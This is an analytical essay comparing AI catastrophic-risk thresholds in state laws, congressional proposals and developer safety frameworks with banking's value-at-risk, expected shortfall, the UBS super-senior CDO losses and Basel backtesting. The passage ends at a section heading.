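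California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model's escape from its developer's control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds for such risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's breach of its own framework. This gives voluntary thresholds some legal force, though vague ones are harder to breach.

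New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature originally set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor negotiated amendments that aligned the law with California's, including its threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will oversee developers. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours.

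These definitions specify how severe a catastrophe must be, but describe its probability only as "foreseeable and material". A developer could therefore know what California counts as a catastrophe and still not know whether a 1% or a 0.001% chance of one is acceptable.

Congress is considering stronger measures. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how much discretion developers would keep:

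- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the regulator's approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider this a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, so it could turn a rate of progress like the one in Anthropic's research threshold into a legal limit. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
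- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It relied on published risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on the developer's size.

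| Instrument | What it measures | Who measures | Who checks | What follows when a model crosses the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Four capabilities, including a doubling in the pace of AI progress | Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; outside reviewers in some cases | Planned safeguards and public reports; a promise to delay only in certain situations |
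| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | High and Critical ability in three areas | OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, leadership and a board committee | Safeguards before release for most High models, and during development for Critical ones |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | OpenAI | OpenAI's own reviewers; regulators in California and the EU | No release unless OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable |
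| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Critical capability levels | Google DeepMind | An internal governance body | A safety case before general release, and tighter security |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Training computation above 10²⁵ operations, then the developer's own risk tiers | The developer | The Commission's AI Office | Duties to test, reduce risk and report; fines for failing to do so |
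| California's SB 53 | Training computation above 10²⁶ operations, then the developer's own thresholds | The developer | The state's attorney general | The steps in the developer's own framework; penalties for breaking it |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | The developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same as SB 53 |
| The three congressional proposals | Results of tests under a new federal regime | Varies; government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | The government could block the model |

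### Numerical limits on risk

Proposals for explicit limits are older than most of these rules. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the general form of a limit, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They give no values for X and Y. They propose pairing risk thresholds with capability thresholds, because risk thresholds are hard to apply. A developer would set a limit on risk, work out which capabilities would breach it, and then make everyday decisions by testing for those capabilities. Koessler et al. think regulators should ultimately set the limits.

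At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. To help them do so, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They cover eight areas, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption, and advise developers to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds because the data are limited. Much of their advice concerns what a model can do, or how much it adds to what people could do without it. This makes the advice easier to apply than a limit on the annual probability of disaster, and it covers harms that nobody measures in deaths.

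For complete limits, with a probability, a harm and a unit of time, people usually look to older industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals of 1986 start from the risks that people already run. A nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the limit is

0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5 in 10 million per person per year.

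Cancer killed about 2 in 1,000 people a year, so the same method gives a limit of 2 in a million for cancer deaths caused by the plant. Deaths are difficult to calculate from a reactor's design, so the regulator's staff also use an intermediate target, that a reactor's core should be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Koessler and colleagues recommend roughly this arrangement for AI, with a dangerous capability in place of core damage.

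Regulators instead derived aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour from accident records and an assumption. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allows one such accident per 10 million flight-hours from all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each be catastrophic, and divided the allowance by 100. European guidance describes this assumption as arbitrary. The resulting limit applies to each type of failure rather than to the whole aircraft.

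Britain's Health and Safety Executive has a frequency limit for accidents of about the size that California defines as catastrophic. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it treats the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. It based the figure on the risk from the refineries and gas stores on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, which British society had been prepared to tolerate after long public scrutiny. If California adopted this frequency, SB 53 would contain a complete risk threshold.

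The aircraft and nuclear figures are expressed in units that don't transfer well to AI. Suppose a regulator allowed AI systems one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, by analogy with aircraft. A developer that ran a million copies of a model continuously would accumulate 8.76 billion hours in a year and could have almost nine catastrophes within the limit. The nuclear figure, 5 in 10 million per person per year, is meant to protect an individual who lives near a plant. Extended to all eight billion people, it would permit 4,000 deaths every year. It would also permit a one in two million chance each year of killing everyone, since each person's risk is the same in both cases. An AI limit would have to specify whether it applied to a model, a developer or the whole industry, and treat a single huge loss separately from many small ones.

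### Should the limits be numbers?

Numerical risk limits can be compared and added up. If five developers each kept their annual chance of causing a catastrophe to one in 10,000, and the risks were independent, the public would face an annual chance of about one in 2,000. A government could decide whether that was too high and tighten each developer's limit. It can't do this with five promises to minimise risk sufficiently. It also can't easily see how much the developers' ideas of a severe outcome differ. They range from 50 deaths, in one OpenAI document, to Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19, which killed millions.

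A number also gives outsiders something to hold a developer to, as Anthropic's research threshold shows on a small scale. The company's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration in AI progress at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the unredacted version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97, as Zinner reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Without a number in the policy, METR could have said only that progress seemed fast. Its access to the unredacted report mattered just as much, because readers of the public version could not have done the calculation.

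People who set a limit before they see a result have less chance to adjust it to fit a model that is ready to ship. OpenAI sets pass marks for its automated tests in advance, but it loses part of this benefit by letting its Safety Advisory Group overrule them on a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. The discretion is useful because a fixed test can miss a new danger or exaggerate an old one. Anthropic gave this reason in 2024 when it stopped specifying its tests in advance.

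The main objection to numerical thresholds is that too little data exist to support them. Bank supervisors had hundreds of trading days to learn from and still refused to rely on estimates of very rare losses. Estimates of AI risk have to draw on expert judgement about events that have never happened, and the experts disagree. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong record of predictions, put it at 0.38%, even though the two groups had spent months exchanging arguments. With a limit of 1%, a developer could have met the threshold by consulting superforecasters instead of specialists.

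That objection is weaker when the estimate is far from the limit. Spread evenly over the 78 years, the specialists' 3% comes to about one in 2,600 per year and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about one in 20,000. The limit borrowed from nuclear power was one in two million. Both estimates are roughly a hundred times that limit or more, so the risk would exceed it whichever group is right. (The estimates cover all AI, so they can't settle how much of the risk any one developer may create.) Imprecision becomes a problem when an estimate is close to the limit. Anthropic's 1.97 is practically indistinguishable from two, because it is hard to measure the pace of AI progress and to work out how much of it automation caused. According to Zinner, METR wrote that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

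Numbers can also make a political decision look technical. No calculation can establish that 0.1% is the right share of existing risk for a nuclear plant to add, or that 50 deaths are a catastrophe and 49 are not. New York's figure fell from 100 to 50 because the governor wanted the state's law to match California's. Such choices are legitimate when a legislature or an accountable regulator makes them in public, but much less so when a company decides how much risk to impose on people who have no say and will not share its profits.

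A developer that avoids numbers still accepts some chance of disaster on behalf of everyone else whenever it releases a model, and a phrase such as "acceptable levels" leaves the size of that chance unstated. This gives public authorities a reason to set the limit, as Koessler and colleagues suggest, even if nobody can yet estimate the risk well enough to decide close cases. The 1996 bank capital rules offer a partial precedent. Their multiplier of three was also a judgement, but supervisors made it openly, after the banks had argued against it, and applied the same minimum to every bank that used its own model.

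## What did value-at-risk leave out, and do AI thresholds leave out the same things?

Value-at-risk marks where the worst 1% of losses begin but doesn't measure how large those losses are. The $100 million portfolio whose daily returns follow a bell curve has a one-day 99% VaR of $2.33 million. On the worst 1% of days it loses $2.67 million on average, not much more than the VaR. If a trader adds a contract that raises the loss to $50 million on the worst half of those days, the VaR is still $2.33 million. A capital requirement based on it doesn't change either, although the bank now loses more than twenty times its VaR on one day in 200.

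If losses follow a bell curve with a mean of zero, the average loss beyond the 99% point is always about 15% above the VaR. Anyone who trusts the bell curve can therefore calculate the rest of the tail from the VaR, and loses no information by reporting only the VaR. Leaving out the losses beyond the VaR becomes dangerous when large losses are rare and don't follow the pattern of small ones.

### Two bonds

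VaR can also rise when a bank spreads its risks. Suppose a bond has a 0.7% chance of defaulting, in which case its owner loses $100, and otherwise loses nothing. A loss is less likely than 1%, so the bond's 99% VaR is zero. A second bond with the same odds also has a VaR of zero. If the two default independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.993² ≈ 1.4%.

That is more than 1%, so the VaR of the pair can't be zero. The chance that both default is only about 0.005%, so the VaR is $100. A risk manager who added the two separate VaRs would get zero.

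Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a good risk measure should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". VaR lacks the one known as subadditivity, which requires that two positions together are never riskier than the sum of their separate risks:

ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y),

where ρ is the risk measure and X and Y are the positions. Banks in the 1990s took this for granted when they objected that adding up separate VaRs overstated their total risk. They were usually right. With a bell curve VaR always satisfies the inequality, and for ordinary portfolios of shares or currencies it seldom fails at the 99% level. It fails for large, all-or-nothing losses that are individually too unlikely to reach the cut-off, such as defaults.

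Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases beyond a chosen cut-off, avoids both problems. At the 99% level it averages the worst 1% of outcomes. For one bond, 0.7 percentage points of that 1% are defaults and the other 0.3 are outcomes with no loss:

(0.7% × $100 + 0.3% × $0) / 1% = $70.

For the pair, both bonds default in 0.0049% of cases, and exactly one defaults in the rest of the worst 1%:

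(0.0049% × $200 + 0.9951% × $100) / 1% ≈ $100.49.

| Holding | Chance of any loss | Largest loss | 99% VaR | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bond | 0.7% | $100 | $0 | $70 |
| A double holding of the same bond | 0.7% | $200 | $0 | $140 |
| One of each bond | 1.4% | $200 | $100 | $100.49 |

A bank with a VaR limit of $50 could hold the double position but not the mixed one, although the double position is about 140 times as likely to lose $200. Expected shortfall correctly ranks the double position as riskier. But it requires estimating the size of losses beyond the cut-off, where there is the least evidence. Bank regulators eventually accepted that trade-off and adopted expected shortfall with a 2.5% cut-off.

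### Pushing losses past the cut-off

A VaR limit can make the worst losses larger. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, modelled an investor who wants the best balance of risk and return but must keep the probability of ending up below a minimum level of wealth at or under a set limit, say 1%. The investor can buy insurance against any future state of the economy. Insurance against the deepest slumps costs the most relative to its chance of paying out, because money is most valuable then.

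The investor's best plan divides the future into three ranges. In good times, the investor behaves like one with no limit. In moderately bad times, insurance keeps wealth exactly at the minimum. In the worst times, whose total probability is exactly α, the investor has no insurance at all. The limit only restricts how often wealth falls below the minimum, so it gives the investor no reason to pay for smaller losses in the worst times. Some of the money for the insurance in moderately bad times comes out of what the investor would have had in the worst times, so the investor loses more in a severe slump than one with no limit would.

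Basak and Shapiro also tried a limit on the expected size of losses. Under that rule, losses were smaller than for an investor with no limit, and for reasonable parameters the VaR rule's expected losses could be several times larger. The strength of the effect depends on how prices move. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added price jumps to the model and found that the investor then bought fuller insurance, which eased the problem.

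*The Emperor has no Clothes* (Daníelsson, 2001) likewise warned that VaR could mislead regulators and in some cases increase risk. Options make this easy. Suppose a bank lowers the limit on the $100 million portfolio to about $2 million, below its current VaR of $2.33 million. Instead of selling some of the portfolio, the trader buys a put option that reimburses any daily loss beyond $2 million, and sells three puts that each oblige the trader to pay out for any loss beyond $2.4 million. At fair prices under the bell curve, the first put costs about $8,500 and the other three bring in about $8,200, so the whole trade costs around $300.

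The portfolio falls by more than $2.4 million on only 0.8% of days, so the 99% VaR drops to $2 million and the trader is back within the limit. But when the portfolio falls by an amount L greater than $2.4 million, the trader now loses

$2 million + 3 × (L − $2.4 million).

A $5 million fall in the portfolio becomes a $9.8 million loss. The options leave the trader worse off whenever the portfolio falls by more than $2.6 million, which happens on about one day in 215. In most years, a manager who looked only at VaR and profits would think the trader had cut risk at almost no cost.

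### UBS and the safest slice

The most expensive case of losses beyond the cut-off seems to have involved no such scheme. UBS, a large Swiss bank, packaged American mortgage securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO divides the income from a pool of securities into slices. The lowest slice takes the first losses, and the "super-senior" slice at the top loses money only after all the others are wiped out. Rating agencies gave the super-senior slice their highest rating, AAA.

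Super-senior slices paid so little interest that few investors wanted them, so UBS kept them. It held about $50 billion of them when the crisis began, according to *Subprime Crisis* (2008), an investigation report by the Swiss bank supervisor, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission. UBS needed that much to earn a worthwhile profit at such a low yield, and it could afford to hold them because the parent bank lent to its trading desks cheaply, on the same terms whatever they did with the money.

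UBS hedged many of these positions and then regarded them as "VaR neutral". They disappeared from important internal risk reports, which showed only the exposure left after hedging. Some of the hedges covered just the first 2% to 4% of losses. On a $1 billion holding, such a hedge would pay out at most $40 million, and UBS would bear any further loss. A bank that expected only tiny price changes would consider the position fully protected. UBS wrote down its super-senior holdings by about $21.7 billion, or roughly 43% of their face value. That was half of the $42.8 billion it wrote off in 2007 and the first half of 2008.

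In its April 2008 report to shareholders, UBS admitted that its investment bank had relied too heavily on VaR to manage risk, which proved "inappropriate" (Risk.net, *UBS report lists failures in risk management*). The commission confirmed UBS's account in all relevant respects and found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks to earn bonuses. They believed the bank was safe, and they kept adding to its super-senior holdings in the second quarter of 2007. UBS ended up in much the same position as Basak and Shapiro's investor, who chooses to leave the worst states uninsured, but it got there because its measurements made that exposure look riskless.

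VaR was only one cause. The commission also blamed trust in the AAA rating, cheap internal funding and stress tests that were too mild. Some staff had considered harsher assumptions, which the bank discarded as unrealistic. UBS also failed to allow for the chance that the insurers behind some hedges would weaken as the CDOs lost value. A simple cap on the face value of holdings could have offset the faulty measurements, but most business lines had none.

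### Thin capital and calm data

Banks elsewhere also held little capital against their trading books. *The Turner Review* (2009), an official analysis of the crisis by Adair Turner, chair of Britain's Financial Services Authority, gives estimates for four unnamed banks in 2007. Their capital requirements for market risk came to between 0.1% and 1.1% of their trading assets. At the bank with the lowest figure, trading assets were 57% of all assets but accounted for only 4% of required capital. A 0.1% loss on those assets would have equalled the bank's entire capital requirement for market risk.

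The regulators' multiplier of three couldn't fix this. Multiplying VaR protects a bank if the model is wrong by a moderate factor, or if losses beyond the cut-off are roughly proportional to VaR. It does almost nothing for a position whose measured VaR is close to zero, because three times that amount is still close to zero. Each of the two bonds, for example, would need no capital under any multiplier.

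The data made matters worse. Many banks estimated VaR from about a year of prices, and the years before 2007 were calm. Suppose a $100 million portfolio had a daily standard deviation of 0.5% in the calm period, which gives a 99% VaR of $1.16 million. If the standard deviation then rises to 2%, losses exceed that figure on 28% of days, although the bell curve still holds. *The Turner Review* points out that banks' balance sheets had grown rapidly relative to their equity since about 2003, while their VaR relative to equity had not. In spring 2007, VaR figures indicated that risk was low. (Low measured risk may also have encouraged banks to take more of it, and to take the same positions as one another.)

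When markets turned, banks began to report exceptions, the days on which they lost more than their VaR. According to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*, UBS had 16 at the 99% level in the third quarter of 2007, whereas a correct model would have produced fewer than one. They were its first since 1998, though a correct model would have produced about twenty in that time. UBS's VaR had therefore been too high for almost a decade before it was much too low. Credit Suisse had seven exceptions in the same quarter, after two in the first half of the year.

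In 2008 UBS's trading losses exceeded its value-at-risk on 50 days, or about once a week. If its daily results had followed a bell curve, that frequency would imply a standard deviation nearly three times what the model assumed.

### Was VaR wrong, or did banks misuse it?

In 1997 Nassim Taleb, an options trader who later wrote *The Black Swan*, attacked VaR as an attempt to estimate the risk of rare events, which he said nobody can do. He argued that a false measure is worse than none, because a pilot who trusts a faulty altimeter may crash, while a pilot without one will look out of the window. He also predicted that after a disaster bankers would use VaR as an excuse, claiming that they had been careful and could not have foreseen the loss.

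Philippe Jorion, a finance professor who wrote a standard textbook on VaR, replied that it gives an approximate range for ordinary losses and was never a description of the worst outcome. He argued that an approximate figure is better than none. He also valued the process of calculating VaR, which requires a firm to find out what it owns and set up a proper risk department. Jorion had studied the 1994 bankruptcy of Orange County, California, whose treasurer had made enormous bets on interest rates. Even a crude VaR would have shown the county's investors that they could lose a great deal.

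After the crisis Finger (2009), in *VaR Is From Mars, Capital Is From Venus*, defended VaR in more detail. Finger worked for RiskMetrics, which sold VaR systems, but his best evidence came from the banks' own disclosures. Bank of America reported only two exceptions in 2008, almost exactly the expected number, after it began updating its data more often. UBS gave equal weight to five years of prices, so its model reacted slowly when markets became volatile. When the bank explained that its 50 exceptions showed "the limitations of VaR", Finger called this feeble, since other banks had managed much better. (It is also close to the alibi that Taleb had predicted.)

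Finger's evidence contradicts part of *The Turner Review*, which recommended that banks use much longer periods of data. UBS had done so and had one of the worst records. The disagreement is partly about what VaR is for. A short data window follows the current market and gives a better forecast of tomorrow's losses, but it also reduces required capital during a boom, just when a bank should be building it up. A long window keeps capital steadier but gives worse forecasts. No window can do both well. In 2007, neither a one-year nor a five-year window contained a nationwide collapse in American house prices.

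Finger drew the same conclusion and thought regulators should stop setting capital as a multiple of VaR, "not because VaR fails to perform as advertised, but because it succeeds". In his view, a ten-day forecast was the wrong basis for capital that has to last through a crisis. He also thought arguments about fat tails had distracted people from a more basic error, which was that banks had described their positions badly. For instance, they had used the yields on AAA corporate bonds to represent a mortgage security with the same rating, and a better probability distribution would not have corrected that.

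The UBS case supports him on that point, but it also weakens the claim that VaR gave useful warnings. Sixteen exceptions in one quarter were a clear signal a year before the worst of the crisis, but by then UBS already owned the CDOs and could not sell them at an acceptable price. The number of exceptions also doesn't show the size of the losses, since a bank may lose less from fifty small exceptions than from a single write-down.

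Jorion was right about the definition of VaR, and Taleb was right about how people would use it. The capital rules made that misuse official, even though nobody at the Basel Committee thought VaR was the largest possible loss. Requiring banks to hold capital of three times VaR has the same effect as assuming that losses beyond VaR will be of a similar size.

### Ten developers under one limit

Frontier safety frameworks concern only severe harms, so their authors have at least looked at the tail. A limit for each developer can still hide the total, as the two bonds show. Suppose ten AI developers each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is

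1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%.

Over ten years, the industry's combined chance of causing a catastrophe is about 9.5%. If a government considers a yearly chance above 0.5% intolerable and applies that limit to each developer, all ten comply by a wide margin, but the public faces twice the yearly risk that the government meant to allow. VaR at the 99.5% level would be zero for each developer but catastrophic for the industry as a whole.

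The ten developers' failures are probably not independent, because developers use similar methods and a technique that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. If all ten failed together or not at all, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be 0.1% instead of 1%, but a catastrophe would involve ten failures at once. In cases of misuse, an attacker can also choose among models. A terrorist group refused by nine developers can go to the tenth, so the public's risk depends mostly on the weakest safeguards available.

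Many developers also judge a model by how much it adds to the risk from what is already available. This is reasonable for a single decision, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is free to download. But the standard sets no upper limit on total risk when a whole industry applies it repeatedly. If each release may raise the risk by a tenth over the existing level, 24 releases can raise it almost tenfold while each meets the standard. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several of the twelve companies they studied measured risk relative to their competitors, and warned that standards could weaken collectively as a result. Anthropic requires its board to approve decisions that rest heavily on this kind of comparison, which may slow the rise in total risk but does not cap it.

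A proper solution would be to set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among developers, much as aviation regulators divided their allowance among 100 possible failures. If the limit were 0.1% a year, ten developers could each have 0.01%. Someone would then have to decide whether a new company gets a share, and whether a company with a hundred times as many users should get a larger one.

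No developer can do this alone, because none knows its competitors' risks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that could supply the missing information. Developers would model how their systems might cause harm and estimate the probability and size of each harm. Independent experts would audit the results, and a regulator would compare them with limits society had set in advance. The regulator would then have estimates from every developer in the same units, but it would still have to allow for risks the developers share, since adding up the estimates assumes the risks don't overlap.

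### Fifty deaths and fifty million

A risk counts as catastrophic in California if it passes the cut-off of 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, no matter by how much. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing 60 deaths, and another has the same chance of causing 50 million. They cause an average of 0.06 and 50,000 deaths a year, but both count as catastrophic risks with the same probability. A numerical limit on the chance of exceeding 50 deaths would not distinguish between the two models either, and it would create the same incentive as in Basak and Shapiro's model. The cheapest way for a developer to meet the limit could be to prevent the accidents that are easiest to prevent, and the worst accidents may be among the hardest to prevent.

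The AI rule's cut-off also excludes smaller harms, which VaR included. A bank's daily loss combines all the small losses in its portfolio, but California counts deaths in each incident separately. If a thousand separate incidents killed 40 people each, 40,000 people would die and no incident would count as a catastrophe under the law.

Expected shortfall would in theory account for the upper end, because it averages the harm beyond the cut-off. For AI, that average would depend almost entirely on a guess about how often the largest disasters occur. Suppose an AI catastrophe would usually kill 1,000 people, but one in every 1,000 catastrophes would kill 50 million. The average is then about 51,000 deaths. If the larger disaster is instead one in every 10,000, the average falls to about 6,000. No one has evidence that could show which of those two rates is right.

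Setting a separate limit for each severity tier avoids this averaging. Britain's government already grades national emergencies in a similar way. Touzet and colleagues describe how its National Risk Register plots threats, from pandemics to cyberattacks, on a grid with separate categories for likelihood and impact, so a rare disaster and a common nuisance can't get the same score.

AI frameworks contain parts of such a scheme. Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and OpenAI's High and Critical levels grade what a model can do. Capability is related to severity but gives little indication of likelihood. The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest in form, because it allows developers to attach probability estimates to their risk tiers, though it does not require them to.

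A complete scheme would lower the permitted probability as the harm grew. Britain's limit for an industrial accident with 50 or more deaths is one in 5,000 per year. If each tenfold increase in deaths required a tenfold lower frequency, the limit would be one in 500,000 for 5,000 deaths and one in 5 billion for 50 million deaths. Nobody could ever check whether that last limit was met, a problem that bank supervisors saw in a much milder form with a 99.999% VaR.

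For the largest catastrophes, other industries combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Touzet and colleagues found this in all five fields they compared: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. Engineers can sometimes give such a guarantee because a machine's design rules out a particular failure. AI developers can't yet do this for a model's behaviour, because training produces its inner workings and nobody fully understands them. Tiers would therefore help more with moderate catastrophes than with the largest ones.

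### Risks that are not on the list

UBS's super-senior holdings were missing from its risk reports because the bank's system gave them a risk value near zero. Leaving a risk out of an AI framework has the same effect, except that no one has calculated the value. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not, so the same ability could trigger action at one company and have no effect on the other's thresholds. A danger can also involve two categories without reaching the threshold for either. A model might be just below the thresholds for hacking and biology and still help someone steal a pathogen's design from a laboratory and then use it. Banks missed default risk in a similar way because they held CDOs in their trading books, where the models mostly measured everyday price movements.

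Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from older high-risk industries. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The scores cover written commitments, so a company that searches widely for new dangers without promising to do so gets no credit. They also depend on criteria from SaferAI, an organisation that had already published its own view of what a framework should contain. Even so, a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that the low scores were not only due to criteria that are impossible to meet.

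*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to lengthen the list of catastrophes that analysts consider. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that no one has imagined. An estimate based on the first two groups gives the third a probability of zero. If the first two groups have a combined chance of 0.02% a year and the third has a chance of 0.1%, the reported risk is a sixth of the true risk, however careful the analysts were.

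Under their proposal, one team would write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. American terrorism insurance provides a precedent. In 2024 a government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium-137 in Atlanta, and the scenario specified the street corner and the wind direction. The separation matters because a vivid story can seem more probable than it is. Underwriters can also reduce exaggerated fears by finding that a popular scenario requires too many unlikely steps.

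Carpenter and colleagues show in a mathematical model that, under certain assumptions about cost, this process gives better estimates than relying on past events. Nobody has tested it on AI, and it can't reveal how many catastrophes nobody has imagined. A rule that doesn't depend on listing catastrophes may be more useful for those. The Swiss commission thought that a limit on the face value of UBS's holdings would have made up for the bank's faulty risk measurements. A compute threshold has a similar advantage because it applies to a large model whether or not anyone has thought of how that model might cause harm.

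## Can the risk figure be checked against events?

A trading loss that exceeds a bank's VaR counts against the model even if nobody at the bank had imagined its cause. Comparing VaR with actual losses therefore tests the whole model, including whatever the modellers left out. In 1996 the Basel Committee built this comparison, known as backtesting, into its capital rules. AI developers have no similar record of catastrophes to check their risk estimates against, so they have to support those estimates with other evidence.

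### How the 1996 backtest works

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) sets out the procedure. At the end of each day the bank calculates a one-day 99% VaR, and a day later it compares that with what its traders made or lost. Each quarter the bank counts its exceptions, the days when it lost more than VaR, over the past twelve months (about 250 trading days).

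A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions in 250 days on average, but luck moves the count up or down. If each day is independent of the others, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of 250. A correct model has an 8.1% chance of producing no exceptions and a 10.8% chance of producing five or more. Ten or more are so unlikely, at about 0.03%, that a supervisor can safely blame the model. The Committee used these probabilities to define three zones. The last two columns of the table give the chance of at least that many exceptions, first for a correct model and then for one whose VaR covers only 97% of days.

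| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Correct model (99%) | Bad model (97%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | – | – |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 | 10.8% | 87.2% |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 | 4.1% | 76.3% |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 | 1.4% | 62.5% |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 | 0.4% | 47.6% |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 | 0.1% | 33.7% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

A bank in the green zone faces no consequences. In the red zone, the supervisor almost automatically raises the multiplier from three to four, and the bank must start repairing its model. For the $100 million portfolio with a ten-day VaR of about $7.4 million, this would raise required capital from $22 million to $29 million.

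In the yellow zone, the multiplier rises by part of that amount unless the bank can show that its model is sound, for example by attributing the exceptions to bad luck or to a sudden jump in volatility that almost any model would have missed. The increase stands if an overseas office reported its positions incorrectly. The increases are meant to make up for the error that the exceptions suggest. With five exceptions in 250 days, losses stayed within VaR on 98% of days. Under a bell curve, the 99% point lies about 13% further out than the 98% point, so a multiplier of 3 would need to rise to about 3.4 (3 × 1.13).

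### Why the Committee refused a single cut-off

If supervisors rejected every model with seven or more exceptions, they would reject only 1.4% of correct models, but they would accept 37.5% of models that cover 97% of days instead of 99%. If returns follow a bell curve, such a model puts VaR at 1.88 standard deviations instead of 2.33, so its figure would have to rise by almost 25% to be right.

Moving the cut-off reduces one error but increases the other. With a cut-off of five exceptions, supervisors would accept the bad model 12.8% of the time and wrongly reject about eleven of every 100 banks with correct models each year. With a cut-off of ten, they would almost never reject a correct model, but they would accept the bad one 78% of the time. The Committee found no cut-off that kept both errors low, so it made the penalty increase with the number of exceptions.

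With four years of results, or 1,000 days, a cut-off of 18 exceptions would keep the chance of rejecting an accurate model and the chance of accepting an inaccurate one at around 1% each. But a bank can completely change its portfolio and its model in four years, and a supervisor wants to identify a bad model sooner.

The daily results are also an imperfect measure of the risk that VaR describes. VaR assumes that the bank's positions stay unchanged overnight, while actual results include trades made during the day and customer fees. Fees can hide exceptions. If the desk with the $2.33 million VaR earns a steady $200,000 a day in fees, its portfolio has to lose $2.53 million before the day counts as an exception, and the expected number of exceptions falls from 2.5 to 1.4 a year. The Committee urged banks to develop a second test, using the profit or loss they would have made with unchanged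 positions. Hendricks and Hirtle thought requiring this could become quite burdensome, and the American rule let banks use the results they already had.

The backtest exposed UBS's bad model within months. In one quarter of 2007 the bank had sixteen exceptions, or days when its loss exceeded its VaR, which put it far into the red zone. But the maximum penalty raised required capital by a third, which added little for mortgage holdings whose measured risk was close to zero. UBS's earlier years without exceptions had counted as green because the rules didn't penalize a VaR that was too high.

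### The figure that nobody tested

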